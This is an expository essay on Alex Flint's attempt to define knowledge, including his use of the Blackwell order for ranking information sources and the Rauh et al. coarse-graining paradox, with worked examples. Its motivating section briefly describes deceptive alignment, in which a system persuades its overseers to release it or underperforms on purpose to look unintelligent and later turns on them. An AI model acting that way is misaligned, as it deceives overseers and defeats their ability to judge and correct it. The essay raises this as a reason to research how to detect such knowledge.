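# Alex Flint's Use of the Blackwell Order to Formalize Knowledge

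## The question Flint was asking, and the definitions he had rejected

Alex Flint, an independent researcher in AI alignment, published "The Blackwell order as a formalization of knowledge" on the discussion forum LessWrong on 10 September 2021. AI alignment is the attempt to build AI systems that use their abilities for good ends. Flint's post reviews *Coarse-Graining and the Blackwell Order*, a 2017 mathematical paper by Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues in the journal *Entropy*. The paper concerns a ranking of information sources that the statistician David Blackwell developed in the early 1950s. One source ranks at or above another when it is at least as useful for every choice a person might face, whatever that person wants.

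Flint suspected that the ranking had something to do with knowledge. He conjectured that knowing about the world means having kept some information and discarded the rest in a way that serves the widest possible range of goals. He was tentative about the idea, and closed the post by admitting that the paper helped only a little. The conjecture is easiest to understand as his next attempt to define knowledge after several earlier ones had failed.

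Flint pursued that inquiry in *The accumulation of knowledge*, a sequence of six posts from 2021. He considered a sealed shipping container with animals, plants and computers moving about inside, and asked what physical facts would make it true that knowledge is accumulating in one corner. He also asked the question about Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule, where nobody has marked out in advance which cells are the thinker and which are the things thought about.

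Flint set out his requirements in the opening post, *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (2021). A definition should give necessary and sufficient conditions for the accumulation of knowledge, and anything that steers the future towards a goal should meet them. It should apply to a region of space without assumptions about the structure of the region or its surroundings. It could use "agent" and "computer" only if it first defined them in terms of physics. A definition could succeed even if nobody knew how to apply it to a real machine. The link to goals matters because most of the definitions he tried describe a match between a thing and its surroundings, without referring to what anyone could do with that match.

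Flint wanted a definition of knowledge for a practical reason. Developers find machine-learning systems by large-scale search, so they can end up with a very capable system without understanding how it works. His working hypothesis was that a thing needs knowledge of its environment before it can have power over that environment, so unexpected knowledge would be an early sign of unexpected power. His recurring example is a robot vacuum cleaner. Its owner might be mildly concerned to learn that it had stored video of the people in the house, but might well switch it off if it had derived a sophisticated model of human psychology.

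Questioning the machine does not help if it may be lying. Flint had in mind what Evan Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment, in which a system comes to understand its own training and produces whatever outputs will persuade its overseers to release it. Such a system must first learn about the training process, and Flint hoped to detect that knowledge by examining the mechanism itself. He also had a more theoretical motive. A ball rolling downhill, a computer approximating the square root of two and a team building a house all reach a target despite disturbances, but only the builders do it by accumulating knowledge. If accumulating knowledge is what distinguishes agents, a physical account of knowledge might explain agency without first separating agent from environment.

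### Resemblance and mutual information

Flint began with the idea of a map that matches its territory. On this view, knowledge accumulates in a region as the region comes to resemble the whole system more closely. An old sailing ship carrying charts of the nearby coast meets this definition. The resemblance can be measured by checking whether the brightness of points on the map predicts the brightness of the corresponding points on the ground. But if the crew stores the same chart as a computer file, the coastline is encoded in the electrical state of the memory cells, and comparing shapes won't detect it. A single snapshot of the computer doesn't show how to decode the file.

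Mutual information gets round the problem of codes. It is Claude Shannon's measure of how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and yes-or-no questions are an easy way to count it. Suppose an object may lie in any of eight equally likely places in the container. Finding it takes three questions. If a computer has scanned the container and written the location to memory, someone who knows the state of the memory needs no further questions, and the mutual information between memory and location is three bits. If the computer has recorded only which half of the container holds the object, two questions remain and the mutual information is one bit. In symbols,

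I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y),

where H, the entropy, is the uncertainty in bits. The calculation needs probabilities, so Flint imagined running the container many times with the object in different places and recording how the memory varied. How the computer writes the location down makes no difference, since any reliable code will show up in the statistics.

But almost everything carries information about its surroundings. The light that enters the computer's camera also hits the computer's case, where a photon may excite an electron or break a chemical bond, so over time the case also comes to carry information about where the object is. Flint gives the larger example of a rock orbiting the Earth. Light reflected from the planet changes the rock's surface at the subatomic scale, which gives the rock an enormous amount of mutual information with human affairs, yet it would be strange to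 say that the rock knows about them.

One reader doubted that the case holds so much information. Let A be a random bit that stands for the object's location, and B an independent random bit that stands for all the other light in the container. Let C be the mark on the case, which is 1 when A and B differ and 0 when they agree. Someone who sees only C learns nothing about A, so the mutual information between C and A is zero. This objection is correct and weakens the example of the case, but the definition still fails because it compares a region with all of its surroundings. Those include both A and B, and C shares a full bit of information with the pair.

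Self-knowledge is a separate problem for the mutual information definition. A computer that examines its own processor with an electron microscope and draws the circuit diagram is surely learning something. But the mutual information between a variable and itself always equals its entropy, I(X;X) = H(X). By this measure, any object, even a rock, already has complete information about itself, so drawing the diagram does not count as a gain.

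### The recorder and the sinking ship

In *Knowledge is not just digital abstraction layers*, Flint tried to define knowledge as mutual information without counting the rock. A digital abstraction layer sorts the detailed physical states of a system into groups, so that the current group is enough to predict the next one. For example, the electrons in a computer's memory cell can be arranged in a vast number of ways, but to predict what the computer will do next, you only need to know whether each cell is high or low. Similarly, the atoms at each position in DNA form one of four bases, so each position holds two bits. Most groupings don't allow this kind of prediction. In the Game of Life, knowing which rows have an even number of live cells is not enough to predict which rows will have an even number at the next step. Flint proposed counting only the information that the groups carry about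 the world. This excludes the marks that stray photons leave on a rock, because they don't belong to any digital abstraction layer.

Defining knowledge as mutual information still attributes knowledge to a data recorder. A computer that stores every image from its camera has at least as much mutual information with its surroundings as one that uses the images to build a model of the room. It also has more than a person, who forgets most of what they have seen but can build models and act on them. Adjusting the layers does not change this. If D is the stored data, M a model computed from D alone and E the environment, then I(M;E) can never exceed I(D;E), since the computation adds no new observations. Replacing recordings with a model therefore never counts as a gain in knowledge and usually counts as a loss. A robot vacuum that did this would score lower just when its owner should start to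 worry about it. This counterexample seems the most damaging because it applies to mutual information however one groups the states.

Flint had also hoped that the layers would solve the puzzle about self-knowledge. He withdrew that claim when a reader pointed out that the group is a function of the detailed state, so the mutual information between a system's groups and its own details equals the entropy of the groups.

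In *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (2021), Flint considered defining knowledge by what a system does instead of by information. On this definition, knowledge accumulates as a thing's actions become more finely tuned to one particular state of its environment. His test freezes the world as a computer-driven go-kart approaches a right-hand bend, swaps in a left-hand bend, and lets the kart carry on. It then compares the kart's performance with how it would have done had it approached the left-hand bend from the start, and repeats this over many similar environments. A kart that uses a camera to plan its turns will do worse after the swap, because it has already partly committed to turning right. A kart that drives straight until it bumps into a wall, then corrects, will do equally well either way.

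The test measures knowledge by the systematic loss. A kart that copes worse with a surprise therefore counts as knowing more, which sounds perverse but makes some sense, because acting on a model means relying on the world to fit it. The test also handles the case of the recorder. Adding sensors and a hard drive that stores everything to the wall-bumping kart doesn't change how it drives, so the stored data doesn't count as knowledge.

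The test fails for a ship that charts a coastline accurately and sinks before anybody uses the chart. No action depended on the chart, so by this definition no knowledge accumulated on board, even though anyone who had boarded the ship would have seen an accurate map taking shape. A reader called Pattern saw no great problem, since the crew acquired information and then lost it. Flint replied that if his vacuum cleaner were building a model of human psychology, he would be concerned whether or not it acted on the model. His reply seems right, because a machine that conceals what it knows may not show it in its behaviour until late. A definition that requires action would therefore fail in the case that prompted the inquiry.

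Charlie Steiner, another reader, suggested instead that people call the chart knowledge because they expect that somebody nearby could read it. In his view, a definition based only on the chart's atoms, with no model of who might read it, will go wrong in odd cases. If Steiner is right, Flint may have failed partly because he wanted to assume nothing about a region's surroundings.

### Information ready for action

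One commenter, duck_master, thought Flint had given up on mutual information too soon. He or she argued that the supposed counterexamples are all real cases of knowledge, and that the rock does know about human affairs. This seems paradoxical because it mixes up two descriptions of the rock, each with its own stock of knowledge. Someone who could examine the rock as a quantum object for long enough would recover the human affairs and the history of every chip and scratch, while someone who could examine it only as ordinary stone would learn roughly its chemistry and its larger fractures. For abstract facts such as 1 + 1 = 2, duck_master proposed looking at how a thing answers questions or how it would bet.

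The position is consistent, but it implies that nearly everything knows a great deal. Another commenter, TAG, asked how knowledge could ever be absent on this view, and duck_master answered that knowledge of a particular fact could be. Flint did not dispute that the information is in the rock, but he wanted to say what a given AI knows in the sense of what it can act on. For that purpose, he treated the rock and the vacuum cleaner's video archive alike, as stores of information from which someone might in principle work out human psychology. He wanted to reserve "knowledge" for what is both informative and ready for action, and he conceded that this might stretch the ordinary meaning of the word. Bets were no use to him either, because a deceptive system might accept losses now to look unintelligent and turn on its overseers later.

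In reply, duck_master suggested that knowledge is ready for action when a thing represents a fact simply enough for an agent to use it easily. A computer that keeps only cryptographic hashes of what it observes, which nobody can feasibly reverse, would then have knowledge that it could not act on. This was closer to what Flint wanted, but he doubted that simplicity alone makes knowledge useful for action. Notches in a piece of wood that record the moon's path over many nights are a very simple representation. A textbook of Newtonian mechanics stored as a PDF is encoded far less simply, but it is more useful for action because it applies to many problems that its author never considered, rather than to one body over some nights.

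Flint returned to the problem on 11 July 2021, a day after the last post of the sequence. He now argued that correspondences between one part of the world and another are far too common to explain what makes a belief true or useful. He imagined an alien artifact that carries a theory of spaceship design, with the lessons arranged so that any intelligent species could learn to read them. He compared it with a data recorder that had travelled the cosmos for so long that a sufficiently intelligent mind could derive the same theory from its contents. The recorder corresponds to the universe in finer detail. Neither object can predict anything by itself, and a clever enough reader could get the same predictions from both. Flint was sure that the two differ but could not say exactly how. He thought it was true that knowledge is whatever lets us achieve our goals despite obstacles, but that this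 only restated the question. His closest approach to an answer was a remark that knowledge in humans seems to be evidence organized and compressed into a form useful for planning towards a variety of goals. He had not yet given "useful" or "a variety of goals" an exact meaning, but two months later he found a way to do so in the paper by Rauh and colleagues.

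## How the Blackwell order ranks sources of information

The mathematics Flint found in the paper begins with a decision maker who wants to know some fact about the world, the state S, which has finitely many possible values. Her decision problem consists of a set of actions and a utility function, which gives a number for each pair of state and action. She cannot see the state, but before she acts she sees an observation whose probabilities depend on it. A table of those probabilities, with a column for each state and a row for each observation, is a channel, which Blackwell called an experiment.

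Flint's post has a small example of each, with three states, two actions and two possible observations:

| | State 0 | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of action 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Utility of action 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Probability of observation 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Probability of observation 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

Each column of the channel sums to 1, since some observation must occur. In state 0, the choice of action makes no difference. Action 0 is right in state 1, and action 1 is right in state 2. The measurement cannot distinguish state 0 from state 1, but it usually identifies state 2.

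Flint does not calculate the value of the measurement, but it is simple to work out if the three states are equally likely. Observation 0 occurs together with state 1 a third of the time, so taking action 0 after it contributes 2 × 1/3 = 0.667 to expected utility, while action 1 would contribute only 0.1 × 1/3 = 0.033. Observation 1 occurs only in state 2, with overall probability 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3, and taking action 1 then contributes 0.3. The total is about 0.967, close to the 1 she would get from seeing the state itself. With no measurement, her best choice is always to take action 0, which is worth 0.667.

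Now suppose that a fault reverses the output 20% of the time. In states 0 and 1, observation 0 appears with probability 0.8. In state 2, it appears with probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26, and observation 1 appears with probability 0.74. Action 0 is still the best choice after observation 0, and contributes 2 × 0.8/3 = 0.533. After observation 1, action 1 contributes 0.74/3 = 0.247, whereas action 0 would contribute 2 × 0.2/3 = 0.133. The faulty measurement is therefore worth 0.533 + 0.247 = 0.78.

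If the fault occurs more than about 32% of the time, action 0 is the best choice after either observation. The measurement then has no value in this decision problem, although it carries some information about the state until the fault rate reaches 50%. Someone with different stakes might still use it, so a single decision problem is a poor guide to how informative a source is.

The fault is an example of a garbling, which means further processing of a channel's output, possibly at random. The processing is itself a channel, λ, whose columns are the old observations and whose rows are the new ones. If κ1 is the original channel, matrix multiplication gives the result:

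κ2 = λκ1.

Here λ has rows (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), and κ2 has rows (0.8, 0.8, 0.26) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.74). The processing may depend on the observation but not on the state. Flint compares it to measuring someone's height and then writing the number down in messy handwriting, which cannot add information about the height.

### Blackwell's theorem

By Blackwell's theorem, a channel κ2 is a garbling of a channel κ1 with the same states if and only if κ1 is at least as useful in every decision problem. That is, whatever the prior probabilities of the states, someone who makes the best use of κ1 expects at least as much utility as someone who makes the best use of κ2. When this holds, κ1 dominates κ2 in the Blackwell order.

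If κ1 is at least as useful for every utility function under one prior that gives every state some chance, the same is true under every prior. This is because expected utility depends only on the product of a state's probability and the utility at stake in it, so doubling the probability has the same effect as doubling the stakes. The lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) set the proof as an exercise.

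Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) took the comparison by usefulness from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, and proved one direction of the theorem, that a channel dominates its garblings. It proved the converse only for two states. Sherman and Stein then proved the converse for experiments with finitely many outcomes, which is the case Flint needs. Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) gave a new proof and removed the restriction to finitely many outcomes.

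The easy direction is that if κ2 = λκ1, then κ1 is at least as useful as κ2. Someone who has κ1 can apply λ to her observation to draw a random substitute, then do whatever she would have done on seeing that substitute in κ2. In every state the substitute has the same probabilities that κ2 would give it, so she expects the same utility as she would with κ2. Her best use of κ1 must be at least as good as this imitation. In the example, the owner of the sound measurement could reverse a fifth of her readings and get 0.78, but she does better by using them unchanged.

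The converse is harder because it assumes only that, for each decision problem, some way of using κ1 does at least as well as κ2. That way may differ between problems, but the conclusion requires a single λ that turns κ1 into κ2 exactly.

*Complementary Information Sources* (2026) includes a compact proof by geometry. Suppose κ2 is not a garbling of κ1. Treat each table with the same shape as κ2 as a point in space, with one coordinate for each entry. The garblings of κ1 form a closed convex set, since tossing a coin to choose between two garblings gives another garbling. The point κ2 lies outside that set, so a flat surface separates them. In other words, there are weights w(y,s), one for each observation y and state s, such that

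Σ w(y,s) κ2(y|s) > Σ w(y,s) (λκ1)(y|s) for every λ.

These weights define a decision problem. Let the states be equally likely, let the actions be the names of κ2's observations, and let w(y,s) be the utility of naming y in state s. Someone with κ2 can name whatever she sees, so her expected utility is the left side divided by the number of states. Someone with κ1 must choose a name based on her own observation. Any rule for doing so is a λ, so her expected utility is one of the smaller values on the right, divided by the same number. A channel that is not a garbling of κ1 therefore gives higher expected utility than κ1 in at least one decision problem.

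*Notes on Blackwell Dominance* (Börgers 2023) reaches the same result using a game. One player chooses a table of losses to make κ1 perform badly, and the other chooses a garbling of κ1 to limit the loss. If the second player has a good reply to each table, then, because the game has an equilibrium, she has a single garbling that is good against all of them.

### Testing for a garbling

The theorem makes it possible to test whether κ1 dominates κ2 without checking infinitely many decision problems. The test is whether some matrix λ has no negative entries, has columns that sum to 1, and satisfies λκ1 = κ2. These conditions are linear in the entries of λ, so linear programming, a standard method for such problems, will either find a solution or establish that none exists. Rauh and colleagues note that this is computationally easy.

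In the example, the matrix for the fault solves the equation in one direction, turning the sound measurement into the faulty one. The only matrix that recovers the sound measurement from the faulty one has rows (4/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 4/3), and negative numbers cannot be probabilities. The equation therefore has no valid solution in that direction, so the sound measurement strictly dominates the faulty one.

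Flint's post writes the equation to solve as κ1λ = κ2, but it should be λκ1 = κ2. By his own definitions, the equation he wrote describes a pre-garbling, where the state is processed before it enters the channel. Authors who put the states in rows, such as Börgers, write the garbling matrix on the right, but Flint puts the states in columns. He corrected some reversed subscripts that readers caught in his statement of the theorem, but he didn't change the equation.

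The slip would change the rankings. Earlier in the post, Flint swaps states 1 and 2 before measuring, which gives a channel with rows (1, 0.1, 1) and (0, 0.9, 0). This channel passes the test as he wrote it. A second swap undoes the first, so the original passes too, and the two channels would tie. But neither is a garbling of the other, because only the original can separate state 0 from state 2, and only the swapped channel can separate state 0 from state 1.

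Flint also warns that rounding errors can make a solvable equation unsolvable. An example at the end of Blackwell's 1951 paper shows that the difficulty comes not only from computer arithmetic. One channel shows a 1 with probability 0, 0.5 and 1 in states 0, 1 and 2. Among channels with two possible observations, it dominates only those whose middle probability is the average of the outer two. It therefore does not dominate a channel with probabilities 0.49, 0.50 and 0.52, even though that channel is almost pure noise.

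To see why, suppose a bet pays 1 in states 0 and 2 and loses 2 in state 1, and the states are equally likely. With the sharper channel, the expected gain from betting is zero after either observation. With the noisy channel, betting only after a 1 has an expected gain of (0.49 − 1.00 + 0.52)/3, or about 0.003, and even this small advantage in a contrived bet prevents the sharper channel from dominating the noisy one.

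A yes-or-no answer to whether one channel is a garbling of another can mislead. The statistician Lucien Le Cam introduced the deficiency, which measures how far a channel is from being a garbling of another, and *Unique Informations and Deficiencies* (2018) builds on it. QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* takes a similar approach, with code that searches for the closest available garbling. In its example, the search matches the target almost exactly in one direction and misses by about 0.14 in the other.

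### Knowing more

Let X1 and X2 be the internal states of two systems. Under the Blackwell order, the first system knows at least as much about S as the second when the channel from S to X2 is a garbling of the channel from S to X1. It knows more if the channel from S to X1 is not also a garbling of the channel from S to X2. Rauh and colleagues use "knows more" in this way, although their puzzle about coarse-graining (merging some of the states) led them to remark that the idea is hard to formalize. Flint does not write out the definition for two agents in his post.

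Like mutual information, the Blackwell order does not depend on how the information is encoded. A paper chart and a computer file of the same chart are garblings of each other, so they rank equally. The comparison is always about a particular S, so one system may know more than another about the coastline and less about the weather.

A system can know at least as much as another and still lack information that the other has. Suppose two witnesses report on a yes-or-no question with even prior odds. One errs 10% of the time and the other 20%, independently. The better witness dominates, because she could imitate the other by reversing a random 12.5% of her reports. But if they disagree, someone who hears both should give the better witness's answer a probability of 69%, down from 90% on her report alone. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* makes the general point that a garbling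 relation between two channels does not determine the joint distribution of their observations.

Many pairs of sources have no ranking. If one person knows only whether the bridge is open and another knows only whether the ferry is running, each will do better than the other in some decisions about how to cross the river. *Quantifying unique information* (2013), an earlier paper from the same research group as Rauh's, turns this into the criterion that a source has unique information, compared with another, only if that information is useful in some decision problem.

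Mutual information ranks more pairs of channels than the Blackwell order does, because it reduces each channel to a number once the prior is fixed. A dominant channel carries at least as much mutual information as any channel it dominates, since garbling a signal cannot add information. However, a channel can carry at least as much information under every prior without dominating. Suppose S is 0 or 1. One channel reports S but gives the wrong value 10% of the time. Another never gives a wrong value but returns a blank 30% of the time. With even odds, the channel with blanks carries 0.70 bits and the channel with errors carries 0.53. By a result in *A Quantitative Version of More Capable Channel Comparison* (2024), the channel with blanks carries at least as much information under every prior, as long as its blank rate is no more than about 47%, but at 30% it does not dominate the channel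 with errors.

The channel that leaves blanks does not dominate, though, because its extra bits don't help with every decision. Someone who must guess S will be right 90% of the time with the channel that makes errors, but only 85% of the time with the channel that leaves blanks, because she has to toss a coin whenever she gets a blank. The ranking reverses if she may decline to guess and a wrong guess loses 20 times what a right one earns. She can then guess safely whenever the channel with blanks gives her a value, but should never guess with the other. *Exact reconstruction thresholds on hypertrees over a symmetric binary alphabet* (2026) notes that the channel with blanks dominates only if its blank rate is at most twice the other's error rate, which is 20% here. *Prior-Free Blackwell* (2025) shows that weaker orders can rank some of the pairs that Blackwell's cannot, but a higher rank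 in these orders no longer guarantees that a source is at least as good for every decision problem.

The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2025) judges experiments by the expected accuracy of the beliefs they produce, instead of by practical payoffs. His accuracy scores are proper, which means that a person expects the best score by stating the probabilities she really holds. Requiring one experiment to do at least as well as another on every such score gives a comparison that he traces to Blackwell's 1953 paper. The Blackwell order is therefore relevant even to someone who wants true beliefs but has no decision to make.

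In *Deference and Infinite Frames*, Weatherson (2026) uses Blackwell's result to study when a novice should defer to an expert, who may be the novice's own future self after learning something. He models evidence without noise, as the set of possible worlds a person cannot rule out. One person's evidence is at least as informative as another's if her set lies inside the other's in every world. Blackwell's result then guarantees that she expects to do at least as well as the other person in every decision, provided that each person's evidence divides the worlds into separate groups and always reveals which group contains the actual world.

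Without that condition the guarantee can fail. Weatherson gives an example with three equally likely worlds, in which a bet returns 3, 9 and −6 respectively. In world 1, the better-informed person cannot tell whether she is in world 1 or world 3, so she declines the bet. She accepts it in world 2 and declines it in world 3, for an expected return of 3. The less-informed person accepts in world 1, where she cannot rule out any world, and in world 2, where she can rule out only world 1. She declines in world 3, for an expected return of 4.

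The better-informed person does worse because she cannot reason about her own evidence. In world 3 she would have known where she was, so in world 1 she should infer from her uncertainty that she is in world 1. Flint, like Rauh and colleagues, excludes such cases by assuming that the decision maker knows the channel and draws every inference it allows.

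## Whether the coarse-graining paradox counts against the order

Using the Blackwell order to define "knows more" has an odd consequence, which is the main subject of the paper by Rauh and colleagues. Suppose that two sources, X1 and X2, both carry information about a state S, and that a function f merges some of the states. Their Proposition 2 establishes that all of the following can be true at once:

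- X1 adds nothing about S for someone who already knows f(S).
- X2 strictly dominates X1 as a source of information about f(S).
- X2 does not dominate X1 as a source of information about S.

By Blackwell's theorem, X1 must then be the better source for some decision about S. Rauh and colleagues find this paradoxical. All of X1's information is about f(S), so they would expect any decision made with X1 to be in effect a decision about f(S). But X2 is at least as good as X1 for every decision about f(S). This is why they remarked that knowing more is hard to formalize.

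### The example behind the paradox

The proof relies on a numerical example, which is easier to follow with a story that is not in the paper. In state 0 a house is empty, in state 1 the family is asleep at home, and in state 2 there is a burglar. Each night an alarm system must keep its siren silent (action 0) or sound it (action 1), based on a single sensor, either X1 or X2. X1 is an erratic sensor that shows a 1 whenever there is a burglar and on a random third of other nights. X2 is a motion sensor that also shows a 1 whenever there is a burglar. It never shows a 1 when the house is empty, but it does on two thirds of the nights when the family is asleep at home.

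| | State 0: empty | State 1: family | State 2: burglar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| X1 (erratic sensor) shows 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| X1 (erratic sensor) shows 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| X2 (motion sensor) shows 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| X2 (motion sensor) shows 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Utility of silence | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Utility of siren | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The function f merges states 0 and 1, so f(S) is whether there is a burglar. The family is at home on half of the burglar-free nights, so the motion sensor gives a false alarm on a third of all burglar-free nights, just as the erratic sensor does. The two sensors are therefore equally informative about f(S). The motion sensor also gives some indication of whether the house is empty, which the erratic sensor does not.

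Mutual information favours the motion sensor. The uncertainty about S is 1.56 bits before any reading. The erratic sensor leaves 1 bit after a 0 and 1.5 bits after a 1, or 1.25 on average, so it carries 0.31 bits. The motion sensor leaves 0.81 bits after a 0 and 1 bit after a 1, or 0.91 on average, so it carries 0.66 bits. (Rauh and colleagues misprint the 0.81 as about 0.42, but their argument does not depend on it.)

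The erratic sensor nevertheless gives the owner higher expected utility. A siren that follows its readings sounds for every burglar, which contributes 1/4, and leaves the family in peace on two thirds of their nights, which contributes 3/8 × 2/3 = 1/4, for a total of 1/2. A siren that follows the motion sensor also sounds for every burglar, but leaves the family in peace on only a third of their nights, for a total of 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8. No other use of the motion sensor does better. The owner could get 3/8 with no sensor by never sounding the siren, so the motion sensor doesn't help her in this problem, although it carries twice as much information about the state as the erratic sensor.

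The erratic sensor, X1, is not a garbling of the motion sensor, X2. In state 0 the motion sensor always shows a 0 and the erratic sensor shows a 0 with probability 2/3, so a garbling that reproduces the erratic sensor must leave a 0 unchanged with probability 2/3. In state 2 the motion sensor always shows a 1 and the erratic sensor never shows a 0, so the garbling must never turn a 1 into a 0. In state 1 the motion sensor shows a 0 with probability 1/3, so this garbling would show a 0 with probability 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9, but the erratic sensor does so with probability 2/3. X2 is not a garbling of X1 either, because the erratic sensor's output has the same distribution in states 0 and 1, so no processing of it can separate them as the motion sensor does.

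So far the two sensors are equally informative about f(S), but Proposition 2 requires X2 to be strictly better. Rauh and colleagues make it so by adding a little noise to X1. For example, if a fault reverses 10% of the erratic sensor's readings, the motion sensor strictly dominates it as a source of information about burglars, but the erratic sensor still yields 0.4625 in the siren problem.

Their other example shows that X2 need not be noisy. Let the three states be equally likely, and replace the motion sensor with one that reports without error whether anyone, family or burglar, is in the house. The erratic sensor now gives false alarms on half of the burglar-free nights. Suppose a bet wins 1 if the family is at home, loses 1 if there is a burglar, and pays nothing if the house is empty. The occupancy sensor carries 0.92 bits about the state but is worthless for this bet, because family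 and burglar are equally likely when the house is occupied. The erratic sensor carries only 0.25 bits, but a reading of 0 rules out a burglar, so betting only on a 0 is safe and has an expected gain of 1/6.

Rauh and colleagues also apply a graded measure, unique information, which their group had defined in an earlier paper. It is based on I(S;X1|X2), the number of bits X1 adds about S for someone who already has X2. That number depends on how X1 and X2 vary together, which is irrelevant to someone choosing between them. The unique information of X1 is therefore the smallest value of I(S;X1|X2) among all joint distributions that preserve the joint distribution of each variable with S. It is zero exactly when X2 dominates X1.

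In the siren example, neither sensor has unique information about f(S), but the erratic sensor has roughly 0.20 bits of unique information about S and the motion sensor has 0.54. Rauh and colleagues then vary the probabilities in the example. The unique information disappears when the two sensors have the same relation to S and grows as those relations become more different, so the paradox does not depend on one particular choice of probabilities.

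### The error in Flint's summary

Flint describes the result differently. In his version, κ1 strictly dominates κ2, but once the same processing λ is applied to the state before it enters each channel, κ1λ no longer dominates κ2λ. This cannot happen. If κ2 = μκ1 for some channel μ, then multiplying both sides on the right by λ gives

κ2λ = μκ1λ,

so κ2λ is a garbling of κ1λ. Rauh and colleagues make the same point in their paper.

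Processing the state can turn strict dominance into a tie, but it can't remove the dominance. One reader of Flint's post gave an example in which κ1 transmits a two-valued state perfectly and κ2 always gives the same output. If the processing turns both states into state 1, neither channel conveys anything and the two tie. The reader asked whether this was an instance of what Flint had described, and Flint agreed that it was consistent with the definitions. The example is consistent with them, but it doesn't support Flint's summary, because tied channels dominate each other.

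Flint's version would apply if both sensors responded only to f(S). The erratic sensor does, so its channel from S consists of f followed by a noisy channel from f(S) to X1. The motion sensor also responds to the family, and f(S) does not record whether they are at home. Averaging over the family's movements gives a channel from f(S) to X2, but applying f and then that channel produces the erratic sensor's table, not the motion sensor's.

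The mistake barely affects Flint's lesson that processing can make information more useful by sending the valuable parts through the least noisy route. A simpler example from Rauh and colleagues is enough to show this. A channel transmits state 1 perfectly but gets state 0 wrong 10% of the time. The states are equally likely, and acting correctly is worth 2 in state 0 and 1 in state 1. Swapping the states before they enter the channel moves the errors to state 1, where they matter less, and raises expected utility from 1.4 to 1.45.

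### Whether the two rankings conflict

A commenter on Flint's post argued that the paradox has an uninteresting cause. X2 dominates as a source about f(S) only if it does at least as well in tasks where utility depends only on f(S) and the action. It dominates as a source about S only if it also does at least as well in tasks where utility differs between state 0 and state 1. The siren problem is such a task, so dominance about f(S) does not guarantee that X2 does at least as well in it. The commenter regarded the paper as a lesson in how not to use the Blackwell order and advised against treating it as progress in understanding knowledge.

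In the siren problem, the best action depends only on f(S), but the loss from a mistake does not. A false alarm does no harm in an empty house but lowers the payoff by 1 when the family is asleep. Both sensors give equally many false alarms, but the motion sensor gives all of them when the family is at home. Rauh and colleagues observe that someone who knew f(S) would always choose the best action and get the maximum payoff of 5/8. This seems to make the problem a decision about f(S) after all, but someone who knows f(S) makes no mistakes, so the difference in loss never affects her.

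The commenter is therefore right. In the original problem, silence is worth 1/2 on average on burglar-free nights. If it were worth 1/2 on every such night, utility would depend only on f(S) and the action, and each sensor would yield 1/2.

Only the product of a state's probability and its stakes matters, so a state with nothing at stake might as well have no chance of occurring. Without state 0, the erratic sensor strictly dominates the motion sensor, because turning half of the erratic sensor's 0s into 1s reproduces the motion sensor's probabilities exactly. The erratic sensor then also carries more mutual information about whether the house contains the family or a burglar, 0.42 bits compared with 0.17.

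The ranking about f(S) therefore depends on how often the merged states occur. If the family were at home on more than half of the burglar-free nights, the erratic sensor would strictly dominate as a source about burglars, and if they were at home on fewer than half, the motion sensor would. The ranking about S does not depend on the prior, as long as every state has nonzero probability. The paradox seems to arise because the statement that X2 is at least as good a source about f(S) involves an average over states 0 and 1, and a decision maker may not care about those states in the proportions the average uses.

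Rauh and colleagues claim that coarse-graining a channel's input never increases its mutual information with S, whatever the prior. Their proof works for the prior used to average the merged states, but once that average is fixed, it does not work for every other prior. In the same figures, when state 0 is very rare, the erratic sensor carries more information than the motion sensor, even though the erratic sensor's channel is the coarse-grained one. This does not affect the broader point that a channel with more mutual information can be less useful, which the channels with errors and blanks already showed.

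### Scrambling the state before it enters the channel

Proposition 3 restates the example for a single source. Suppose that before each reading of the motion sensor, some process replaces the true state with one drawn at random from the states that share its value of f(S). On a night without a burglar, the sensor would then be equally likely to respond to an empty house or a sleeping family, regardless of the true state. This pre-garbling keeps f(S) and discards everything else about the state. It turns the motion sensor's channel into the erratic sensor's, so it raises expected utility in the siren problem from 3/8 to 1/2.

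The commenter objected that this compares the real channel with one that does not exist. The motion sensor does respond to the family, and an improvement in a world where it didn't seems to have little to do with knowledge. This is largely fair as a criticism of Proposition 3. The scrambling requires a process that responds to whether there is a burglar, and an owner with access to that process would do better connecting it directly to the siren. Rauh and colleagues acknowledge that f(S) would be better than either channel in such a case.

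They think the effect could still matter where people rely on a proxy, such as a brain scan for neural activity or GDP for prosperity, but cannot base the decision on it directly. Data simulated from the proxy might then support better decisions than data on the thing itself. The objection also does not affect Proposition 2, because the erratic sensor and the motion sensor are both real sources in the example, and an owner might have to choose between them.

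Rauh and colleagues also suggest that one could see X2 as having additional information that lowers expected utility. This is misleading, because the owner of the motion sensor can ignore any part of a reading that does not help her. Her problem is that the false alarms happen on nights when the family is home, and ignoring information cannot move them to nights when the house is empty.

### What remains of the paradox

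The example shows that an appealing inference about knowledge fails under the Blackwell order. Even if everything Ann knows about S comes through f(S), and Bob knows more than Ann about f(S), it does not follow that Bob knows more than Ann about S. The inference is valid if knowledge is measured by mutual information under a fixed prior. The example does not show that the Blackwell order is inconsistent or that it misjudges either sensor.

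However, the inference is valid in the Blackwell order whenever Ann's source is noiseless, so that f(S) determines her observation. If Bob's source dominates hers for f(S), he can process his observation to reproduce hers with zero error on average over the merged states. The error must then be zero in every state that has some chance of occurring, so the same processing works for S. The paradox therefore arises only with partial, probabilistic knowledge, where it matters which states the errors occur in. It is a small loss if a definition doesn't allow the inference in those cases, because Ann's errors may really be less harmful than Bob's.

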